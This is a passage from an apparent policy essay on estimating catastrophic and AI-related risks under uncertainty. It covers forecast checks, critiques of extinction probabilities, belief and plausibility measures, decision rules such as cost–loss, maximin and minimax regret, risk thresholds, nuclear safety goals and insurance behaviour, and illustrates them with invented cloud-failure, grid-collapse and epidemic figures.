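| Cloud failure | $3.6bn | $4.5bn | $13.5bn |
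| Grid collapse | $3.2bn | $4.5bn | $18bn |
| Epidemic | $2.7bn | $4.5bn | $22.5bn |

Some of these changes are implausible. A $20bn cloud failure every two years would be hard to miss, so the official can largely ignore the top right-hand figure. Experience doesn't rule out the bottom right-hand figure, so the official should also ask where each input came from, and mark it as a count of real events, the output of a model or somebody's opinion. Sometimes an input that has passed through several reports began as one person's guess, which later authors repeated without the original caveats.

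A second team can make its own estimate from the same brief without seeing the first team's answer. If one team arrives at $2bn and the other at $20bn, a published range of $3bn to $6bn is clearly too narrow. Agreement is less informative, since both teams may have relied on the same sources.

Two teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing from their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each team lists 20 kinds of catastrophe and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about ten are missing. The real number is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same things and miss the same things. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the missing catastrophes would be.

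Forecasters should be able to name evidence that would halve or double their number. For the epidemic, a forecaster might halve the estimated frequency if every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, and double it if a trial showed novices completing the hardest laboratory steps with a model's help. If no finding would change the number, it probably reflects the forecaster's attitude to AI more than the evidence.

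The remaining check is whether the decision changes within the stated range. Suppose a safeguard would halve the epidemic's frequency. With a loss of $20tn, it would save an average of $0.1bn a year if the epidemic occurs once in 100,000 years, $1bn if once in 10,000 years and $10bn if once in 1,000 years. At $50m a year, the safeguard is worth buying in all three cases, and further work on the frequency would be wasted. At $0.8bn a year, it pays for itself only if the epidemic occurs more often than once in 12,500 years. The range includes frequencies above and below that threshold, so the official needs a rule for deciding in such cases.

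### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

For some risks, critics think no estimate would pass these checks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to them, and that it can't do so with a forecaster's hunch.

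Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. A motor insurer uses accidents by similar drivers, and choosing a different set might change its estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

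A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how much energy an impact would need to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no comparable theory exists for either.

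Track records can't settle which forecasters to trust on extinction risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave answers close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the limits of scoring with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

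These numbers are enormous because most of the events in the test are not rare, and luck in forecasting them hides the difference between the two forecasters. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule. An organiser can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. But a forecaster who does well on a thousand questions about earthquakes, coups and bank failures has still shown little about their ability to forecast AI extinction, so the objection about reference classes still holds and is the main one.

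Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change everything are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also encourage high answers, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that happens. The point about recruitment is fair, but the one about scoring is weaker, because a forecaster who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible ought to answer about 0.5%, close to the top of the range, even without a scoring rule.

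Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI has some probability in mind, and that calling a risk "negligible" only makes the estimate harder to criticise. Numbers also let people track how an estimate changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, this example shows the value of numbers for forecasting a war, and wars have many precedents.

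A reader of the essay raised a more damaging objection, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about extinction, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they criticise. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, which is a respectable political principle, but people who might die in a catastrophe can similarly demand proof from those who want to take the risk.

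Another reader pointed out that the assumptions behind the probability are unclear. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against one common use of these probabilities, multiplying them by an immense loss and presenting the product as the benefit of a policy. When informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100, so do the products. The argument doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, and it is compatible with policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

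It also applies much less to bounded losses, some of which have a historical record, such as those from ransomware. An engineered epidemic falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reference classes are a matter of degree, and they support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. But they would extend their scepticism to catastrophes that threaten billions of lives.

### Belief and plausibility

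If a single probability hides how little people know, they could report their ignorance separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three sides hidden. Of the three you have seen, one has a star and two are blank.

- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
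- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star among six sides, which gives 1/6. This is the **belief**.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are known to be blank, which leaves 4/6. This is the **plausibility**.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the hidden sides, and it would close if you turned the die over. In general, an expert divides 100% between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

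belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The last formula leaves out I, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part would turn out like the known part. Two people can therefore have the same belief and very different probabilities. With C at 0.05%, someone who puts N at 49.95% gets a probability of 0.1%, while someone who puts N at 0.15% gets 25%. They disagree only about the case against a catastrophe, and it would help them to know that before they argue.

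Lohn then combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% represent. If they represent only ignorance, meaning neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and its plausibility is 1.

If the remainders are instead evidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042.

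In a third version, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. This gives C = 0.045 and N = 0.255 for the first expert, and C = 0.06 and N = 0.24 for the second. If both experts reviewed the same evidence, the analyst can use logarithmic pooling, which works like an average.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
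| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Depending on the technique used to combine them, the same two answers, 15% and 20%, produce beliefs from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls the variety of techniques and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. In one of the stranger results, ten experts are each 15% confident of a catastrophe and have no evidence against it. If the analyst treats them as independent, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, even if all ten have read the same article.

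Two numbers are also harder to use than one. An official deciding whether a safeguard is worth $0.8bn a year can't multiply the loss by both and get one answer. In public debate, alarmed people could cite the report for a plausibility of 1, while relaxed people could cite it for a belief of 0.03. Forecasters have far less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, and Lohn acknowledges that their answers might be less accurate.

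The best part of Lohn's proposal doesn't need the algebra. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. The answers can show whether a 10% estimate rests on a great deal of evidence or almost none.

### What rounding throws away

The best evidence against replacing a number that is more precise than the evidence supports with "low", "medium" or "high" comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests, and the forecasters relied mostly on judgment.

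The researchers measured each forecast's error with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.4² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used a vague phrase, and scored it again. The table shows the median increase in error.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
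|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official intelligence phrases | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two bands | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their errors were already small. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises that to 0.0625. Rounding to the official phrases raised their errors much less than rounding to seven equal bands, probably because the official bands are narrower near 0 and 100%.

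This shows that a number can be informative without a formula behind it. But the finding may not apply to rare catastrophes. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and every question had an answer by the end of the study. Nobody can identify superforecasters for catastrophes in the same way. The forecasts were also in whole percentages, so the study couldn't test whether anyone can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk.

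The results for extreme forecasts are also mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median error rose by 32%. For forecasters as a whole, the median error fell by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic scoring rule, which suggests that many of them had been overconfident.

An institution can keep forecasters' exact answers for its calculations and round only what it publishes. One significant figure is usually enough. It turns 21.5% into 20% and leaves 0.3% unchanged, whereas rounding to the nearest 5% would turn 0.3% into zero.

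### Words and numbers

Readers also disagree about what words for probability mean, a problem that rounding doesn't capture. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", as Friedman and colleagues recount. The officer who wrote this thought it would sound discouraging, but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs landing, which failed.

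Experiments show that this kind of misunderstanding is common. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases from intelligence reports. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases from the UN climate panel's reports on people in 24 countries. The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but readers tended to understand such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They understood the phrases better when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

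Verbal scales are especially poor for catastrophes because they have no terms for very small probabilities. The lowest phrase on the official American intelligence scale, "remote", covers 1 to 5%. An epidemic with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance both fall below it, although the first justifies spending a hundred times as much on prevention. "High confidence" is even worse, because analysts sometimes use it to mean that a claim is likely and sometimes to mean that their evidence is good.

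People can also understand the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. A comparison and the basis of the estimate help readers interpret the number. For the epidemic, a report could say, "The chance is about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is half the chance of a grid collapse in any given week. Experts' guesses range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and no past cases support any of them."

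## Setting the rule that leads from figures to action

Officials who know a risk estimate and its uncertainty still need a decision rule, a stated way of getting from estimates to an action. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same safeguard. Choosing the rule before the estimates arrive is safer, because afterwards people can pick whichever rule leads to the decision they wanted.

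### The cost–loss rule

The simplest rule comes from weather forecasting. Suppose protection costs K, and without it a loss of L occurs with probability p. Paying for protection costs K, and going without costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when K < pL, or

p > K ÷ L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson) gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. If a safeguard only reduces the probability of the loss, from p to q, it is worth buying when K < (p − q)L, where K is the cost of the safeguard and L is the size of the loss.

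Take the invented cloud failure (A), grid collapse (B) and engineered epidemic (C), with expected annual losses of $1bn, $1.5bn and $2bn. A safeguard costs $2bn a year and halves the frequency of B and C. It saves

½ × $1.5bn + ½ × $2bn = $1.75bn a year

The saving is $0.25bn less than the safeguard costs, so under the cost–loss rule the official should reject it. But the saving depends on C's frequency, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 per year is a guess. The safeguard would break even at 1 in 8,000, and nobody can measure the difference between those two frequencies.

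These losses leave out deaths. Counting them at the earlier figures of 30 million deaths and $13m per death avoided would settle this case, because the safeguard would be worth buying even if C happened only once in 100,000 years. But a safeguard that did the same job for $20bn a year would break even if C had about a 1 in 10,700 chance of happening each year, which is again too close to the estimate to tell whether the safeguard is worth buying. Because counting deaths doesn't remove this difficulty, the rest of the example uses money alone.

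The cost–loss rule minimises the average cost over many repetitions. That suits a farmer who faces a hundred frosty nights, but not someone whom a single loss could ruin. Lecture notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may never reach the threshold for action, even though the event would bankrupt the client. In the example, the safeguard costs each American about 74 cents a year more than it saves on average. Many people would pay that much, because the safeguard halves the chance of an epidemic that would cost each American nearly $60,000.

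The rule is also easy to apply with the wrong probability. As with the urns of marbles, the right probability is the average of the possible values, which can be far from the middle value. If 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally credible, the average is about 1 in 2,700, and the safeguard saves $4.45bn a year. Even an official who is 97% sure of 1 in 10,000 and puts 3% on 1 in 1,000 should still buy the safeguard. Much of the apparent conflict between the cost–loss rule and more cautious rules therefore comes from using a best guess instead of the average.

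### Deciding with only a range

When people can't agree even on rough weights for the possible frequencies, they can use other rules that need only the range. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, including the price of the safeguard.

| Frequency of C | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2.7bn | $3.85bn | Without, by $1.15bn |
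| 1 in 10,000 | $4.5bn | $4.75bn | Without, by $0.25bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $22.5bn | $13.75bn | With, by $8.75bn |

**Worst case.** Under the most popular of these rules, which Bradley calls maximin expected value, the official compares the choices at the least favourable frequency. The worst figure is $22.5bn without the safeguard and $13.75bn with it, so the official buys. Only the bad end of the range counts under this rule, so whoever supplied the highest estimate controls the decision. The official would buy whenever the top of the range was above 1 in 8,000, however weak the evidence for it.

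An older version, from the statistician Abraham Wald, compares the worst outcomes instead of the worst averages. In the example, the worst outcome is the epidemic whether or not the official buys the safeguard, and buying it adds $2bn to the cost. An official who followed this version would pay to rule out a catastrophe or make it smaller, but never just to make it less likely.

One compromise is to take a weighted average of the best and worst figures, where a more pessimistic official puts more weight on the worst. This rule favors the safeguard when the worst figure gets more than about 12% of the weight. The evidence can't determine the weight, which reflects the official's attitude.

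Under **minimax regret**, the official chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. The largest possible regret from buying the safeguard is $1.15bn, which occurs if C turns out to be very rare. The largest from not buying is $8.75bn, so the official buys. This rule counts wasted money as well as disaster, and it is less sensitive to the top of the range than the worst-case rule. With the bottom of the range at 1 in 100,000, the top has to be above roughly 1 in 4,200 before the rule favours the safeguard.

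However, an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a light safeguard leads to total costs of $1bn if the risk is low and $10bn if it is high, while a strict one leads to $8bn and $4bn. The largest regret is $6bn for the light safeguard and $7bn for the strict one, so the official picks the light one. Now someone proposes halting the technology, which would cost $20bn if the risk is low and nothing if it is high. The largest regrets become $10bn for the light safeguard, $7bn for the strict one and $19bn for the halt, so the official switches to the strict safeguard. Lobbyists could exploit this by adding extreme proposals to the list of options.

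**Robust decision making** looks for an action that does tolerably well across the whole range of probabilities. In the version Bradley describes, an action passes if its expected benefit is above a required level under every probability still in consideration. The result depends on how large an expected cost the official will accept. With a limit of $15bn a year, only the safeguard passes. With $10bn neither choice passes, and with $25bn both do. Researchers at RAND developed a more exploratory version, in which a computer tests each plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions under which it fails. The planners then try to repair the plan. This works well when they can invent better options, such as a cheap monitoring system that they can expand if warning signs appear. It helps less when the official must give a yes or no within days.

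With the full range, the worst-case and regret rules both favour the safeguard, as does the robust rule with a $15bn limit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range is lopsided in dollar terms. It extends tenfold in each direction from the best guess, but a catastrophe ten times more frequent would add $18bn to the expected annual loss, while one ten times less frequent would remove only $1.8bn. Any rule that gives weight to the ends of the range will therefore tend to favour protection, and the main question is whether 1 in 1,000 belongs in the range.

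### How wide should the range be?

Deciding under ambiguity means deciding without full confidence in any one set of probabilities. Most theories of how to do this start from a given range of probabilities, so they leave this question open. Bradley argues that they therefore only partly serve insurers, who must first decide which probabilities to include.

Hurricanes show how hard that is. Bradley cites a 2007 assessment, prepared for a Florida commission, that used 972 models. The standard database for the American Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major, so past storms provide little evidence for telling good models from bad ones. An insurer that took every model seriously would have to charge more than customers would pay. Companies usually average the models instead, weighting each by how well it would have predicted past storms. Bradley objects that averaging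 makes sense only for models with similar structures, and that there are so many ways to score models that almost any reasonable answer could come out best under one of them.

His alternative is to arrange the probabilities in nested sets. A small set gives a precise estimate in which scientists have little confidence, and each larger set gives a vaguer estimate that deserves more. The decision-maker then decides how much confidence the decision requires. The higher the stakes, the more confidence it needs, so the wider the set. Only then does the decision-maker apply a rule such as the worst case to whatever is in the set. With invented confidence levels for C, it could look like this:

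| Confidence required | Frequency of C | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Decision under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 9,000 | $1.6bn to $1.9bn | Reject |
| Medium | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 | $1.25bn to $2.75bn | Buy |
| High | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $0.85bn to $10.75bn | Buy |

The approach sensibly has scientists judge how much confidence the evidence supports in each range, while the decision-maker, whose money or citizens are at stake, judges how much confidence is enough. It also shows why research can be valuable even when it leaves the best estimate unchanged. If a year's work on C confirmed the estimate of 1 in 10,000 but narrowed the high-confidence range to between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 9,000, the official could justifiably reject the safeguard.

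Insurers can use the same reasoning to set capital and prices. In one of Bradley's examples, three models imply different losses, and the insurer wants a chance of ruin below 0.2%. A cautious insurer that considers all three models needs about $10m of capital, while a reinsurer willing to rely on one needs $8m. This difference gives them a reason to trade. Bradley adds that some rare and extreme events may be uninsurable unless the public sector takes on part of the loss.

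The most important step in this approach, choosing a range of probabilities, is harder for frontier AI. Hurricane modellers can at least argue from 300 storms and the physics of warm water. For an AI system that escapes human control, there is no agreed way to decide which range deserves high confidence. Because the stakes are as high as they could be, the required range may run from nearly zero to a half, and the worst-case rule then favours almost any restriction that might help. The decision is harder still if a restriction could itself prevent the cure for a major disease, because the official then needs a wide range for that possibility too.

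### Fixed limits on risk

Many industries set a risk threshold, a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, so that they don't have to decide case by case. American aviation rules say that failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely shouldn't happen more than once in a billion flight hours. SaferAI's paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

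Regulators often use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The safeguard in the example costs $2bn and saves $1.75bn. That cost is not grossly disproportionate, so an operator in this middle band would have to buy the safeguard. Critics say the standard is vague and discourages innovation.

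In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that regulators set risk limits in three ways. Some look at risks that people already accept, for example by driving. A few compare costs and benefits systematically, mainly in shipping. Most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country. Copying has made 1 in a million per year a common limit for an individual's risk of death, but it has produced much less agreement about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British authorities accept a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of such an accident from the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities reject a risk a thousand times smaller for fixed installations and tunnels.

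Shipping regulators derived their limit from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. This would be a poor method for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery and most of the harm to people who never bought the product.

The best argument for a threshold is that a company commits to it before learning how much risk its model is estimated to pose. A developer with a finished model and impatient investors has a strong incentive to decide that the estimated risk is acceptable. A threshold in units of harm also lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and engineered epidemics consistently, and it leaves developers free to find the cheapest way of meeting it.

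But a developer can still adjust its risk estimate to fall below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit for a loss above $1tn is 1 in 10,000 per year. A developer that estimates the probability at 1 in 12,000 may proceed, while a critic who estimates it at 1 in 8,000 would stop it, and no evidence could settle their disagreement. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection to thresholds. To make manipulation harder, they suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the overall estimate.

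The scope of a threshold matters as much as its level. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, but replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Splitting a risk into more categories without tightening each limit would allow more risk overall. A limit that covers harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. If a threshold covers only the risk that a new model adds, someone must also define the baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each developer includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

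They propose that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would first set a risk threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable. They would then model how harm could occur to work out which abilities would push an AI model's risk above that threshold without extra safeguards. Companies would rely mainly on these abilities as capability thresholds, which testers can check much more reliably than a probability of disaster. Exceeding the risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto, or to run more tests.

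This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it only moves the weakest estimate to another step, since somebody still has to estimate how much risk comes with a given ability. And if a risk threshold is only one consideration among several, a company can override it whenever the others are pressing. The proposal's main safeguard is therefore the requirement to notify someone with a veto.

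### The nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulation has used numbers in this way for forty years. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For two decades, regulators required reactors to withstand hypothetical severe accidents, with several independent layers of protection. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?"

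In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed pairing each limit, above which a risk was unacceptable, with a lower goal. For every 10 billion kilowatt hours of electricity, for example, the limit was 10 delayed cancer deaths and the goal was fewer than two. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for the same output. The proposal gave deaths in a single large accident more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small ones.

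The proposal also included a spending rule. Operators that met the limits would still have to make improvements costing up to $1m for each delayed cancer death prevented and $5m for each early death prevented. To prevent economic damage, they would have to spend up to twice the expected saving, because the estimates were uncertain and some harms had no figure. An official who applied this factor of two to the example would pay up to $3.5bn for the safeguard, so they would buy it at $2bn. The factor is crude, but it is public, fixed in advance and independent of anyone's view of what belongs in the range.

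The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release of radioactive material if the fuel did melt. Two moderate requirements are easier to check than one extremely low probability. An AI regulator could likewise assess how often a model's safeguards fail and, separately, how much damage would follow if they did.

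The commission adopted final goals in 1986. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and there is a matching goal for cancer. The policy "was not a regulation" (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*), but it influenced the guidelines that the staff use to decide whether existing plants need upgrades. The staff screen out proposed requirements that would make little difference to safety by comparing them with figures derived from the goals. When the staff proposed revising the policy, the commissioners warned against adding too many quantitative guidelines (NRC, 1999).

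Regulators call this approach "risk-informed". They consider calculated risk alongside engineering judgment, safety margins and independent layers of protection, and a plant with a low calculated risk must still meet the other requirements. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, similarly combine probability estimates with requirements that apply whatever the estimates are. The balance can shift as confidence in the estimates grows. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a proposed rule for advanced reactors that would have departed from earlier practice by requiring a measure of overall risk.

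The nuclear goals are a more encouraging precedent for AI in their procedure than in their numbers. The commission used numbers well while distrusting the overall total. But its engineers knew the failure rates of valves and pumps and understood how the layers of protection worked. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet offer comparable guarantees for AI models as opaque as current ones, so an AI regulator that borrowed the risk calculations would lack much of the knowledge that supports them for reactors.

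### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to deciding by calculation. In the mild form that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to this form. Stronger forms prohibit any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

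The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 2000s that the strong principle gives no guidance, because restrictions also carry risks. Forbidding an AI model might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also stop researchers from developing a vaccine against a natural one. An official who had to avoid every possible serious harm could neither release the model nor forbid it. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some dangers, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

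Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators consider very bad outcomes even when they are improbable and buy a margin of safety, as a household buys insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thought it could be sensible to eliminate the worst case, provided this doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. More recently, according to Carpenter and colleagues, he has argued that regulators must allow for this kind of uncertainty because it will not go away.

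The safeguard in the example easily fits the narrower principle, because it costs about $6 per American per year and reduces the chance of a disaster, with no obvious danger of its own. A general ban on frontier AI is a much harder case, because it could cause enormous losses, and some of those losses would be deaths. The principle allows such a ban but requires its supporters to estimate the losses, which involves much of the calculation that precaution seemed to avoid.

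### Why one infinite loss swamps everything

Some people treat human extinction as infinitely bad. Under the cost–loss rule, an infinite L makes K ÷ L zero, so the official should pay any price to prevent extinction, however small its probability. Carpenter and colleagues call it naive to assign an infinite or massive loss to a single imagined event and let that determine policy.

The rule fails more completely than this, because it can't rank the options. Half of infinity is still infinity, so a safeguard that halves the chance of extinction leaves the expected loss unchanged. If a ban also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, perhaps because humanity would then lack a defence against another threat, the expected loss is infinite with or without the ban.

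Replacing infinity with a huge finite number makes the sums work, but a single guess can then determine the total. Suppose someone describes an event with a probability of 1 in a billion per year and values the loss at a billion trillion dollars. That event adds $1tn to the expected annual loss, more than 200 times as much as A, B and C together. Nobody could show that the probability wasn't a thousand times lower, and anyone could make a new scenario dominate the total by imagining a worse loss.

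If extinction is listed separately from other outcomes, officials can take it seriously without this arithmetic and decide openly how much to spend on reducing the risk. Carpenter and colleagues add that anyone who considers the worst possible scenario should also consider humanity's likely best response to it. Otherwise, officials will imagine the disaster in full but assume that nobody does anything about it.

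### Waiting for information

Suppose the three frequencies for C are equally credible, and a study will identify the right one in a year. Buying the safeguard now gives an average net benefit of $2.45bn a year. An official who knew the frequency would buy only if it was 1 in 1,000, and the average net benefit would be $2.92bn a year. Knowing the frequency is therefore worth about $0.47bn for each year the official can use it.

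Whether to wait depends on what the official can undo:

| Choice | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Sign a ten-year contract for the safeguard now | $24.5bn |
| Wait a year for the study, then decide | $26.3bn |
| Buy now, and cancel after the study if C is rare | $28.7bn |

The official should wait if the contract is binding, even though the safeguard is a good purchase on present evidence, but should buy now if the contract can be cancelled. No real study could establish that an epidemic happens once in 10,000 years rather than once in 1,000, but partial evidence has value in the same way, as long as some possible result would change the decision.

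Releasing a model is often harder to undo than adding a safeguard. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still withdraw it. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before publishing the weights than before releasing a model that stays on the developer's servers, even when the estimated risk is the same.

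## Guarding against complacency and overreaction

People can misapply even a good decision rule because they find small probabilities hard to act on. In experiments, some people treat a small chance of a large loss as zero, while others pay far more to avoid it than the expected loss justifies.

### How people respond to unlikely losses

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. The researchers found a similar split when they raised the loss to $40.

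In an online experiment with smaller probabilities, 1,041 Dutch homeowners imagined owning a house in an area that can flood, with €60,000 of possible damage and no government compensation. They then said what they would pay for full cover at nine yearly flood probabilities, starting at 1 in 10,000. At that probability the expected loss is €6, but about a quarter of them would not pay even €1. This group included 59 people who refused insurance at every probability.

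The economist Howard Kunreuther explains such refusals with a threshold of concern, a probability below which a person treats a risk as zero, usually without being aware of it. Among the homeowners, those who worried about flooding or expected to regret being uninsured had lower thresholds, while education made no difference. But the answers were inconsistent, and nearly half of those who ever bought cover offered at least once to pay more for cover against a less likely flood than a more likely one.

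The evidence that people neglect unlikely but large losses is mixed. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. But in a later experiment that held the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told participants the exact probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and 63% made choices consistent with the standard theory of rational choice.

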